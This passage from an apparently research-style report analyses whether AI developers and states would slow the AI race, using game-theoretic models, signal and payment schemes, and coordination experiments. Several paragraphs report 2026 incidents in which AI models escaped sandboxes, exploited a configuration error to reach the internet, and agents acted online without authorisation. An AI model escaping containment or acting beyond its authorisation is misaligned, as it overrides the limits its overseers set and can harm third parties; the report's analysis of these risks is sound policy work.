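| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes, if a rival's commitment is credible | More firms make the race more dangerous |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Not enough to create a second symmetric outcome | One symmetric equilibrium for each information condition |
| Abraham and colleagues | Depends on the advantage of being first | Cooperation becomes more stable if the risk exceeds that advantage |
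| Root | Not in the one-shot game | Mutual sabotage, unless shared existential risks enter |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | No | Racing only |

The models' conclusions follow from their assumptions about the prize, the danger and what counts as a slowdown. None of them is based on measurements of what a real company or government would gain or lose, so they cannot show which row of the table describes the actual race.

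### What companies and governments say they want

Several leaders of AI companies have said that they favour a joint slowdown. Hassabis and Amodei did so in January 2026. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing. After the letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, Altman told reporters that he thought pacing was in everyone's interest and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In September, Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support.

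These statements are weak evidence that the race is a coordination problem, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would make them too. Those players also prefer joint slowing to joint racing and would welcome an agreement that bound everyone to slow. The two games differ in what a player would do if its rivals slowed and nothing forced it to follow. Hassabis's answer bears most directly on this, because the question assumed that all his competitors would pause. Amodei's complaint that an enforceable agreement is hard to get fits a prisoner's dilemma better. In a coordination problem, players need assurance that the others will comply, but once they have it, they don't want to cheat. He may have meant only that he does not trust some of his rivals.

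Companies may also want a joint slowdown for reasons unrelated to danger. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A price-fixing cartel is a prisoner's dilemma because every member wants high prices, but each gains by undercutting the rest. If the critics are right, we couldn't infer from the companies' support, even if it were sincere, whether they would hold back. Bueno de Mesquita suggests a more generous reading in the UChicago Harris account, that firms may support common rules because these ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The rules would ease that pressure whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game.

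The case against slowing is just as hard to interpret. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing alone would hand the lead to China, where freely available models are catching up. But someone who would gladly slow alongside China could share that fear. Someone who thought the race was a prisoner's dilemma would have to say that the United States should race even if China had verifiably stopped. Axios also notes that about 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, which is a reason to resist even a joint slowdown. If that reason is strong enough, the players may prefer racing together to slowing together.

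Evidence about governments is thinner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats official statements, new safety institutes and opinion polls as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. One such statement is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain in 2023. It raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI but did not oblige anyone to slow development. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, concedes that current investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to benefit from racing. The public seems more cautious. According to the LessWrong post, 63 percent of Americans in a February 2026 Pew poll said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly. Voters do not choose how fast a laboratory works, but they can make racing politically harder for a government.

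Better evidence would come from what developers do when a rival slows. If a developer has to delay a model for a reason unrelated to danger, such as a chip shortage, its competitors face a small version of the question that Hassabis answered. If they used the time for more safety testing, they would be behaving as though slowing were a strategic complement. If they sped up to take the customers, that would support the sceptics, although a short delay might not show what they would do in a lasting slowdown.

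A trial would provide better evidence of the companies' payoffs than public statements do. Two companies could agree to suspend one kind of work, such as automating AI research, for a few months, and let evaluators who could not intervene examine the records afterwards. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each company would be tempted to keep working wherever it expected to escape notice, but if it is a coordination problem, a company that trusted its partner to stop would not be tempted. Internal documents could also help, because a company's own estimates of what it would lose from a six-month delay, with and without the same delay for its rivals, would supply two of the numbers that all these models have to assume.

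## Would any developer or state slow alone, and could payments make one do so?

Private letters and public verdicts both rely on a player that would slow even if all the others raced. In the seven-letter rule, that player is developer A when it receives letter 1. If no honest evidence could ever make a developer willing to slow alone, then even in a race that is a coordination problem, all developers racing, whatever letters they received, would be an equilibrium however the letters were designed.

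### How likely the most alarming state has to be

With two developers, it is enough that one would slow alone. Morris and colleagues assume a state in which every player would slow alone, but note that their results hold under a weaker assumption. In the seven-letter rule, B relies on A whenever it slows.

In the middle state, each letter after the second covers only about two thirds as much probability as the one before, so high danger can support at most seven times its own probability. To cover the whole middle state, which has probability 0.6, high danger needs a probability of at least 0.6/7, or about 0.086. In the running example it has 0.1, which is only slightly above this minimum.

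This requirement almost disappears if slowing is risk-dominant. Suppose the two gains in the middle state were +3 and −2 instead of +2 and −3. Each letter could then cover one and a half times as much probability as the last. Even if high danger had a probability of one in a million and the middle state had the rest, about thirty letters would guarantee a slowdown. Morris and colleagues show more generally that, with two players, a risk-dominant outcome remains achievable as the probability of the dominance state shrinks towards zero. That probability cannot be exactly zero, because then no letter would make anyone slow alone.

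### Does a second unsafe system add danger?

In the race model with payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for a disaster, there is no dominance state, which is a level of danger at which a developer would slow even if its rival raced. Slowing alone leaves the danger *p* unchanged and gives up an even chance of winning, which lowers the developer's expected payoff by 1 − *p*. Even at a danger of 90 percent, it loses 0.1.

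This result depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. That makes sense if the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. Now suppose instead that every system anyone builds causes a disaster with its own independent probability *p*, whoever wins. (This variant is not a published result.) If both developers race, they avoid a disaster with probability (1 − *p*)², and winning and losing cancel out, so each expects

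−9[1 − (1 − *p*)²] = −18*p* + 9*p*².

A developer that slows alone still expects −1 − 8*p*, because only the rival's system exists. Its gain from slowing is the difference,

(−1 − 8*p*) − (−18*p* + 9*p*²) = −1 + 10*p* − 9*p*² = (9*p* − 1)(1 − *p*),

which is positive whenever *p* lies between 1/9 and 1. The table compares the gain from slowing alone under the two assumptions.

| Danger *p* | Only the winner's system can cause a disaster | Each system adds its own risk |
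|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.95 | −0.52 |
| 10% | −0.90 | −0.09 |
| 20% | −0.80 | +0.64 |
| 30% | −0.70 | +1.19 |

In the variant, the gain from slowing alongside a rival is still 10*p* − 1, so the coordination problem exists only when *p* is between 10 and about 11 percent. Above that range, each developer slows regardless of what the other does, and a monitor could simply publish the evidence.

How much a monitor can achieve depends heavily on which of the two assumptions holds. In the earlier case, *p* is 30 percent with probability one quarter and 2 percent otherwise. If only the winner's system matters, no signal rule guarantees any chance of a slowdown. If each system adds its own risk, publishing the true figure guarantees a slowdown with probability 0.25, the best public alarm raises this to about 0.62, and private letters raise it to just under 0.75. Disagreement about whether warnings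 could ever stop the race may therefore come from disagreement about whether a second unsafe system makes the world more dangerous.

The risks from two systems could be partly independent. If one system carries a danger of *p*, slowing alone is worthwhile only if the second adds at least (1 − *p*)/9. For example, if one system carries a danger of 20 percent, two must carry at least 29 percent, compared with 36 percent if their risks are fully independent. Developers that use similar methods might build systems that are either all safe or all unsafe, and then the second would add little danger. But some harms do add up. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI and agents built by Anthropic separately took unauthorised action on the internet. Those incidents were far from a disaster, though, and the risk of a takeover by a single system might not add up in the same way.

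In the variant, slowing alone is easier when there are more developers, but this does not necessarily help a monitor. With five developers, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so slowing while the other four race is the better choice when the danger exceeds 1/21, about 5 percent. But below 10 percent, a developer would race if the others slowed. The choices are no longer strategic complements, and one developer's slowing gives the others no reason to follow.

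### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading developers stopped some of their work during 2026, which is some evidence of what they would do alone. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running models (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). By early September, Anthropic had temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. It did so because agents in test environments had acted on the internet without authorisation, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Later in September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI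 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A company that stops to repair its own faults is not slowing in the sense of the three-state table, since even a developer with no rivals would want to stop its agents from breaking out. Repairs can even help a company race. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and then restarted training. A rival watching this would learn that OpenAI had had a breach, but little about whether OpenAI would slow down if it learned of a danger common to all developers.

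The August pause is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company was concerned by an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own safety rules. The evidence about Astra is the kind of finding a monitor would report, because it concerned what the model could do. But the two developments came within weeks of each other, so nobody can tell what OpenAI would have done on the evidence about Astra alone.

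Anthropic came closest to slowing while rivals raced when it decided in November to delay pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January. Its CEO, Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more, in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

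Smaller-scale research has continued during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), although Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its security has not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. One aim is to protect the company's model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which a company has commercial reasons to do even if it does not fear a disaster. A six-week delay is also much less than slowing in the race model, which amounts to leaving the race.

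So there is now some evidence that one developer will slow alone by a few weeks at the level of danger it currently perceives. Because one such developer can start a chain, this might be enough for a monitor that wanted a joint delay of similar length. But it is weak evidence that a developer would slow alone for a year. Amodei argues that voluntary steps are not enough and that only a law can ensure wide compliance. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on the same day, but only with proposals for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and for shared safety standards.

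A state could lose even more than a developer by slowing alone. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year-long American pause could erase that lead.

### Paying one player to go first

If no developer would slow alone, someone could pay one to do it. In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) studies a principal who offers contracts to several agents, where each agent's contract affects the others. He asks what the principal loses if it cannot get the agents to play its preferred equilibrium, or if it must offer everyone the same contract.

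*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024), a lecture on this literature, gives an example with two agents. Taking part in a project costs each agent 1 if the other also takes part and 2 if it does so alone. If the principal pays each agent 1 for taking part, joint participation is an equilibrium, but so is nobody taking part. If the principal instead pays one agent slightly more than 2 and the other slightly more than 1, the first takes part whatever the other does. The second knows this and joins, so joint participation is the only equilibrium. The cheapest way to guarantee participation with public offers therefore treats identical agents unequally, a method economists call divide and conquer. Halac also shows that when a choice becomes less attractive to an agent as others make it, guaranteeing the outcome costs no more than making it one possible equilibrium.

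The same method works in the middle state of the running example, where a developer loses 3 by slowing alone. Publicly offering one developer just over 3 to slow guarantees that both will, because once that developer has accepted, the other gains 2 by slowing and needs no payment. Getting each developer to slow regardless of the other would take an offer of just over 3 to both, or just over 6 in total. The payer can publish everything it knows about the danger, because the payment now makes one developer slow regardless of the other, as high danger did in the letters.

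The order of payment matters when the players differ. Halac describes a firm that raises money from two investors, one with 1 unit of capital and the other with 2. The project's chance of success is proportional to the capital it attracts, reaching certainty at 3 units, and each investor could safely earn 10 percent elsewhere. If the firm secures the larger investor first, it pays that investor 15 percent and the smaller one 10 percent, for a total of 0.4 units. Securing the smaller investor first costs 0.5 units, because that investor would demand 30 percent. By analogy, a payer might do best to approach the leading developer first, since its slowing would reassure the others most. But the leader may also have the most to lose, which would raise its price.

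A payer can prefer a ranked scheme without being completely pessimistic about which equilibrium developers will choose. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, studies a large class of games in which such a scheme is best under every assumption about equilibrium choice that is more pessimistic than potential maximisation. For two identical developers, potential maximisation means choosing the risk-dominant equilibrium. A payer that trusted them to do so could offer each just over half a point in the middle state, for a total of just over 1.

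### Hiding who goes first

A payer that plans for the worst can also cut the cost to about 1 if it can keep its offers private. The method comes from research on teams. Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that if a firm can observe only whether a project succeeds, and wants to be sure that everyone works, it must promise unequal bonuses even to identical workers. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, found that this depends on workers knowing one another's contracts. If each worker knows only their own bonus and the odds of each possible ranking, the cheapest scheme pays identical workers the same.

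Their example has two workers whose tasks must both succeed. Working costs a worker 1, and a worker who shirks still completes the task half the time. The firm pays a bonus only if the project succeeds. A worker who is sure that the other works needs a bonus of 2, and one who expects the other to shirk needs 4, so the public scheme costs just over 6. A worker who thinks the other equally likely to work or shirk needs about 2.67. If the firm can keep both workers that uncertain about their rank, it can guarantee that both work by offering about 5.33 in total. Halac and colleagues attribute the saving to assurance being most valuable to a worker who is pessimistic about the other.

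The same idea saves more in the middle state, where the payment depends on slowing itself and not on the success of a joint project. The calculations that follow are not published results. Suppose the payer announces that it will toss a weighted coin and, with probability just over 0.6, privately offer A just over 3 to slow. B does not see the result, but it knows that the offer alone makes A slow more than 60 percent of the time, which is enough for B to slow without payment. A can work this out, so it slows even when it receives no offer. The expected cost is just over 1.8.

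The payer can hide B's position as well, with numbered letters like the monitor's. Letter 1 now contains an offer of just over 3, and the payer sends it to one of the two developers in 2 percent of cases. Every other letter contains an offer of about 0.47. A developer that gets one of these letters thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to have a lower number, and at those odds an offer of 0.47 is just enough to make slowing worthwhile. The expected total payment is just over 1.

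| How the payer makes its offers in the middle state | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Just over 3 to each developer, publicly | Just over 6 |
| Just over 3 to one developer, publicly | Just over 3 |
| Just over 3 to A in just over 60 percent of cases, privately | Just over 1.8 |
| Numbered private offers, so that neither knows its rank | Just over 1 |

The final figure arises because a developer that is equally likely to come first or second gains (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5 on average by slowing, so half a point each makes up the difference. Large offers are still necessary, because without them no letter would make a developer slow alone, but they need not be rare. If letter 1 goes out in just over a third of cases, the other letters need not offer any money, and the expected total is the same.

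Hiding the ranks saves more as the number of developers grows. Suppose there are five, and each one's gain from slowing rises in equal steps from −3, if no others slow, to +2, if all the others do. Paying each enough to slow even if no others do costs just over 15. Public payments in a fixed order cost 3 + 1.75 + 0.5, or 5.25, and payments with hidden ranks cost about 2.5.

Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if the offers are private and the agents hold passive beliefs. An agent with passive beliefs who receives an unexpected offer still assumes that the others' offers are as it had expected. The payer in the example has the same problem unless it commits to the coin toss, because once B relies on the offer to A, the payer saves money by never making it. Halac and colleagues assume that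 the firm can commit to its scheme, and they show that secrecy loses its advantage if agents can prove their terms to one another. Such proof would bring the price in the middle state back to 3.

Uncertainty about the game itself might have the same effect as secrecy. In Heijmans (2023), *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, a principal contracts with agents who are uncertain about the underlying conditions. The reward each agent needs is again the average over all the ranks it might hold, so identical agents receive identical rewards. So if each developer estimated the danger with a small private error, equal payments might be enough without secret letters.

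### What could serve as payment

Anything that makes slowing more attractive relative to racing can serve as a payment, as long as the payer can observe who has slowed. Liability does this by making racing more expensive. A penalty of just over 3 for racing in the middle state would work as well as a payment of just over 3 for slowing, and nobody would have to pay it if everyone slowed. Liability deters catastrophe least, because a company can lose no more than it owns and a catastrophe might leave no court to sue in. Damages for smaller harms are easier to set. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, and each organisation might have a claim. But developers would be liable for accidents, not for speed, so a careful one could race without paying anything.

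Public funding could compensate a developer for idle data centres, or pay it to do safety research while its capabilities work stops. The sums would be large. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock exchange in November 2026. Governments usually have to publish what they spend, so they would find it difficult to make hidden offers and would have to pay the higher price of a public one. The developer could save the money and spend it on racing later, so instalments paid for as long as the slowdown lasts would work better. A generous enough subsidy may also attract new companies that start racing in order to be paid to stop.

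In the race model, where winning the whole race is worth 1, a developer that slows alone at a danger of 12 percent loses 0.88. Hiding ranks lowers the expected total payment to about 0.68, but the payer must still be able to honour an offer of 0.88 when it comes up. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) starts its chain of incentives with a rare and very large bonus, and lists the principal's limited funds as the first obstacle to using the method, followed by imperfect confidentiality.

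A security guarantee can be cheaper, because the guarantor can make it depend on what the rival does. Suppose a guarantor promises just over 3 to any player that slows while its rival races, and nothing otherwise. In the middle state, slowing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both players slow and the guarantor never pays. The offers of just over 3 described above cannot avoid payment this way, because each depends only on the developer's own choice. The guarantor would have to know whether the rival was racing, which it might learn from reports of conduct.

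An ally might promise to protect a state that slowed, or to share its own AI with it, if a rival pulled ahead. It is unclear whether any ally could keep this promise. The state would need help once its rival had superintelligence, and an ally might be unable to protect it without an equally powerful system, which the ally would have had to race to build.

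## Do people reason as the theorems assume?

Numbered letters and ranked payments remove the racing equilibrium only if each player works out what its rival will do and trusts the rival to have reasoned the same way. Economists have tested parts of this in experiments, mostly on students playing for small sums. A player typically chooses between a safe action, which corresponds to racing, and a risky one, which corresponds to slowing and pays only if others take it too. Applying the results to AI developers is again an inference.

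### Where groups end up when nothing rules out racing

Worst-case selection allows for players settling on the equilibrium the monitor likes least. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) studied which equilibrium people reach in a game modelled on currency attacks. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona playing in groups of 15. The safe action paid 20 or 50 points. The risky action paid *Y*, between 10 and 90 points, if enough of the group chose it, and fewer people were needed as *Y* rose. In 13 sessions everyone saw *Y*. In the other 12, each student saw only a private reading of *Y* that could be wrong by up to 10 points.

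Most students played safe below some value of *Y* and took the risk above it, so a lower threshold means the group is more willing to act together. When everyone sees *Y*, the game has many equilibria. In the best one, the group takes the risk whenever joint success pays more than the safe action, and in the worst, only when *Y* is so high that one person can succeed alone.

| Safe payoff, and how many must join | Best equilibrium | Risk-dominant equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Observed, public information | Observed, private information |
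|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, fewer | 20 | 34.6 | 73.3 | 26.6 | 29.4 |
| 20, more | 20 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| 50, fewer | 50 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| 50, more | 50 | 67.4 | 76.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

No group with public information came close to the worst equilibrium, and when the safe action paid 50, the average threshold was within three points of the best one. Public information lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points compared with private readings, so groups took the joint risk slightly more often. Public information did not make their behaviour more erratic, as some theorists had feared. The payoffs alone explain 82 percent of the variation in thresholds. Adding whether information was public or private, the city and the order of play raises this to only 89 percent.

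Pairs did even better in an experiment by Szkup and Trevino, *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*. They matched 202 students at New York University in pairs that mostly stayed together for 50 rounds. The risky action cost 18 points and returned θ points if both players chose it or if θ was at least 100. At θ = 30, a player who takes the risk gains 12 if the partner does too and loses 18 otherwise. These are six times the gains of +2 and −3 in the middle state of the running example.

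Risk dominance predicts that players will play safe whenever θ is below 36. But in the treatment where both players knew θ exactly, more than 77 percent of the 22 students had a threshold of 18, the lowest value at which joint success pays, so they would have taken the risk at 30.

Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, had students change partners every round within groups of eight. In one version, the safe action paid a known amount *X*, and the risky one paid 80 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. At *X* = 50, the risky action was worth choosing only if a player was at least 62.5 percent sure that their partner would choose it too, which is close to the 60 percent a developer needs in the middle state. Across this version and another with different payoffs, two of the ten groups that knew the payoffs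 settled on the safe action at the lowest value of *X*. In the other eight, 77 percent of choices were risky.

This evidence suggests that a monitor that published the middle state would often get a slowdown, even though the theory doesn't guarantee one there. It supports the defenders of disclosure more than it supports worst-case planners. But the students had no history of playing safe against each other. According to Heinemann and colleagues, earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found that pairs reach the best equilibrium even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 do so only after coordinating well in other games. It therefore helps that there are few leading developers, but their history of racing may not help.

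### Learning the chain instead of deducing it

Cabrales and colleagues also tested whether a chain of reasoning can change what people do. In their private-information treatment, *X* was equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, and each student received a signal that narrowed it to two or three values. The safe action is better whatever the partner does only when *X* is 90. But students with either of the two highest signals should play safe because 90 is possible, and those with the next signal should play safe because their partner may have one of those signals. After four steps of this reasoning, everyone should play safe whatever their signal. Racing spreads in the same way in the email game.

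The prediction came true, but only after about 30 of the 50 rounds. By the final rounds, students with the lowest signal chose the risky action only 12 percent of the time. Their written comments showed no sign that they had worked through the four steps. They seem to have learned to avoid the risky action because it had left them with nothing.

The second version of the game had smaller payoff differences but the same four steps and the same predicted outcome. Only four of the eight groups reached that outcome. Two others ended up always taking the risk, and the remaining two took it 60 and 66 percent of the time.

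In the first five rounds, students with the lowest signal behaved much like students who knew that *X* was at its lowest value, so the chain had little effect until the students had practised. Developers might face a joint slowdown only once or twice, too few times to learn a signal rule by trial and error. Rubinstein doubted that people would behave as his email game predicts, because they do not reason by mathematical induction, and Cabrales and colleagues conclude that he was partly right.

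This result gives a monitor reason to doubt that numbered letters would work the first time. But it also makes public announcements look safer, because if people don't carry out long chains of reasoning, small private doubts about the danger are less likely to unravel a slowdown than the email game suggests.

### How many steps people take

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, measured the number of steps more directly. In her ring games, each player's payoff depends on the choice of the next player around a circle, and the last player has an action that is best whatever anyone else does. The player before the last must rely on the last player to choose that action, the player before that must rely on both, and so on. She found that 93 percent of subjects were rational, 71 percent also believed that others were rational, 44 percent also believed that others believed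 this, and 22 percent went at least one level further.

In the seven-letter rule, a developer with letter 1 needs only to be rational, one with letter 2 must also believe its rival is rational, and each later letter adds another order of belief. A monitor could shorten the rule by stopping this chain early and telling both developers to race in the remaining middle-danger cases. The table combines Kneeland's percentages with the guarantee that each shortened rule would give if everyone reasoned far enough. The guarantees are not published results.

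| Letters the monitor uses | Share of Kneeland's subjects who reasoned far enough for the last letter | Guaranteed probability of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 71% | 0.17 |
| 1 to 3 | 44% | 0.38 |
| 1 to 4 | 22% | 0.52 |
| 1 to 7 | At most 22% | 0.70 |

The best public alarm gives almost exactly the same guarantee as the first row and requires developers only to be rational. The private letters start to do better at the third step, which fewer than half of the subjects took. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that the game itself may affect how deeply people seem to reason, so the percentages are only a rough guide. A developer that stops partway along the chain might also slow because it trusts its rival.

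If the obstacle were a lack of ability, AI companies and governments could overcome it by hiring people who can follow seven steps of reasoning, and the monitor could help by publishing the argument. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, tested whether ability is the obstacle with pairs of ring games in which some players' payoffs differ only in their labels. A subject who changes his choice when another player's payoffs are relabelled must be reasoning about how that player thinks, even if he does not believe the player is fully rational.

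They conclude that limited ability does not explain why at least 60 percent of subjects stop reasoning early. The choices of 88 percent fit a model in which people think others may follow a rule of thumb, such as choosing the option with the largest possible payoff. Subjects who were able to reason further but doubted that others were rational earned more on average than the rest, so their doubts may have been sensible. Expert staff could have the same doubts about a rival company's board or a foreign government.

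Even modest doubt weakens the letters. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival will race despite a letter calling for slowing. In the running example, the letters can cover states with a total probability of at most about 0.55, down from 0.7. With 25 percent doubt, the limit falls to about 0.38. If the monitor ignored these doubts and used the seven-letter rule unchanged, the chain would break at letter 2, where B's expected gain from slowing is almost zero.

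### Vague signals make people pessimistic

Numbered letters are deliberately vague about the danger and about what the rival knows, and Szkup and Trevino's experiment gives reason to worry about that vagueness. They varied the accuracy of the private readings of θ and compared students' thresholds with the theory's predictions. In the table, the error is the standard deviation of a reading, and the last column shows the choice at a reading of 30, where the stakes are those of the middle state.

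| Error in each reading | Students | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold | Choice at a reading of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | Several are possible | 22.1 | Most take the risk |
| 1 | 38 | 35.3 | 27.6 | Theory: safe. Typical student: risky |
| 10 | 40 | 28.3 | 40.2 | Theory: risky. Typical student: safe |
| 20 | 44 | 18.7 | 35.8 | Theory: risky. Typical student: safe |

The students took the risk less readily when their readings were vague. The theory predicts the opposite, because players with vague readings should rely more on their shared starting view of θ, which was favourable in this experiment. When Szkup and Trevino asked other groups for their beliefs, those groups estimated θ accurately on average, especially when the readings were precise. But they were too optimistic about their partner when the readings were precise and too pessimistic when the readings were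 vague.

In the seven-letter rule, a developer with letter 3 is barely confident enough to slow down, so it races if uncertainty makes it even slightly more pessimistic than the monitor assumed. A clear public finding might instead make developers more confident in each other than the theory predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the students' information was vague due to random error around θ, while the letters are vague by design.

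In an experiment reported in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025), subjects relied too heavily on their private information when the outcome depended on another person, but not when they faced the same kind of decision alone. If developers do the same, a company whose own tests look reassuring may give the monitor's verdict less weight than the models assume. More testing could help. In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, also by Szkup and Trevino, subjects could choose how precise their information would be. Those who chose more precision behaved more steadily and were readier to take the joint risk than the theory predicts.

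### Public and private messages

Experiments on information design itself are scarce. Ziegler (2021), in *Optimal (mis)coordination under uncertainty*, registered a laboratory test of the prediction that a sender should communicate publicly when each player's action makes the other's more attractive (strategic complements) and privately when it makes the other's less attractive. As predicted, public signals were most persuasive with complements. In the opposite case, public and private signals were equally persuasive, contrary to the theory. Senders learned from this and communicated publicly more often.

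The result supports a public announcement under permissive implementation, since the theory behind it concerns players who obey recommendations. The result provides little evidence about the worst case, in which graded private signals are supposed to do better. One search found no experiment that gave players signals designed to make a single outcome the only equilibrium, but one search is not enough to show that none exists.

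A public message can also work for reasons unrelated to its content. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) gave players random signals unrelated to their payoffs. When the signals were public and easy to notice, groups used them to coordinate. The signals acted as focal points in Schelling's sense, which suggests that a monitor's call to slow could guide developers even if they already knew everything in it. Private signals reduced the power of the public ones, so a monitor that sends letters and also makes an announcement may weaken the announcement. Strongly correlated private signals also swayed players, even though following them was not an equilibrium. So if numbered letters persuaded students to slow, the chain of reasoning might not be the cause.

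Explaining the rules may help too. In *Information transparency and equilibrium selection in coordination games*, Liu and Riyanto studied games in which a central authority uses rewards or punishments to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Players chose the better equilibrium significantly more often when they learned how the scheme determined their final payoffs. A government that pays or penalises developers would then do well to publish its scheme, although a guarantee costs more with a published scheme than with hidden ranks.

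These experiments cannot show whether communication matters more than the signal rule. Heinemann and colleagues did not let students communicate, whereas the heads of AI companies can telephone each other. The evidence on repetition is stronger but mixed. Repetition determined whether the predicted outcome appeared in the groups studied by Cabrales and colleagues, but thresholds changed little over eight rounds in the experiment of Heinemann and colleagues.

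### Ranked threats in Lima

The closest test outside the laboratory of a chain that starts with one player concerned property tax. A city that can punish only a few people has a coordination problem. If most taxpayers pay, it can punish each of the few who don't, but if many refuse, the threat to each is weak. Ranking taxpayers and threatening them in order should solve this, because the first on the list is sure to pay, so the second faces the full threat and pays too.

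Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, tested divide-and-conquer threats on 13,432 late payers in a district of Lima in 2021. The city could seize money from about 400 bank accounts a month. It warned everyone in the control group at once. In the treatment group, it gave the 400 highest-ranked taxpayers a deadline averaging six weeks, and moved new people into the top 400 as others paid. The next 400 learned that they faced seizure within 12 weeks and might move up at any time. The rest learned only that they could move up to the second group.

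Over five months, the ranked group paid 9.2 percent more tax, or 7.5 percent more after adjusting for a few large payments. The city made almost the same number of seizures in both groups, 533 and 531, but sent the ranked group about a third as many notices and legal warnings. The district then adopted a simplified version of the scheme.

The effect came mostly from taxpayers at the top of the list. The six-week deadline greatly increased payment, while being second in line increased it only slightly and being lower down reduced it slightly. Kapon and colleagues note that people delayed even when paying at once was better, which their basic model does not allow for. Threats worked in small batches, with the city using the capacity freed by one payment to make the next threat credible. Taxpayers didn't have to predict how those above them would respond.

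For AI, this suggests paying or warning one developer, confirming that it has slowed, and only then turning to the next, instead of relying on all of them to reason through the sequence at once. The inference is loose, because the taxpayers were households and small owners rather than organisations with analysts, and they were responding to threats, not to information about a danger.

### Bank stress tests

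Bank stress tests are the closest real example of a public verdict meant to prevent a run. If share prices move when a regulator publishes the results, the results contained new information. It is much harder to show that a pass prevented a run, because nobody can see what lenders would have done without it. In 2009, the US Federal Reserve published results for the 19 largest American bank holding companies while the Treasury stood ready to supply capital to those that could not raise it. The money, rather than the results, may have reassured the lenders who stayed, so the episode does not show whether a signal works without a guarantee.

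A pass can also fail to reassure. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a state rescue that October. The test measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb hypothetical losses and did not forecast whether lenders would stay. Dexia's case therefore does not refute Inostroza and Pavan's model, in which the regulator passes a bank only after working out that investors will support it.

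### An experiment that could decide

A laboratory experiment could compare a public verdict with private letters using the running example's payoffs, but with the probability of high danger set to 0.15 and that of middle danger to 0.55. Letters could then guarantee a slowdown with probability 0.7 even if each player expected its rival to make a mistake 10 percent of the time. Without this margin for error, a failure of the letters would show only that students make small mistakes.

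One set of pairs would hear a public alarm in both states, which makes slowing possible but does not guarantee it. Another would hear the best narrow alarm, which guarantees slightly less than 0.25. A third would receive the letters. Every pair would first play 20 low-danger rounds, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other player does, so that they have a history of racing when the monitor's message arrives. Half of the pairs in each set would be allowed to exchange messages before choosing, which would show whether talking matters more than the signal rule.

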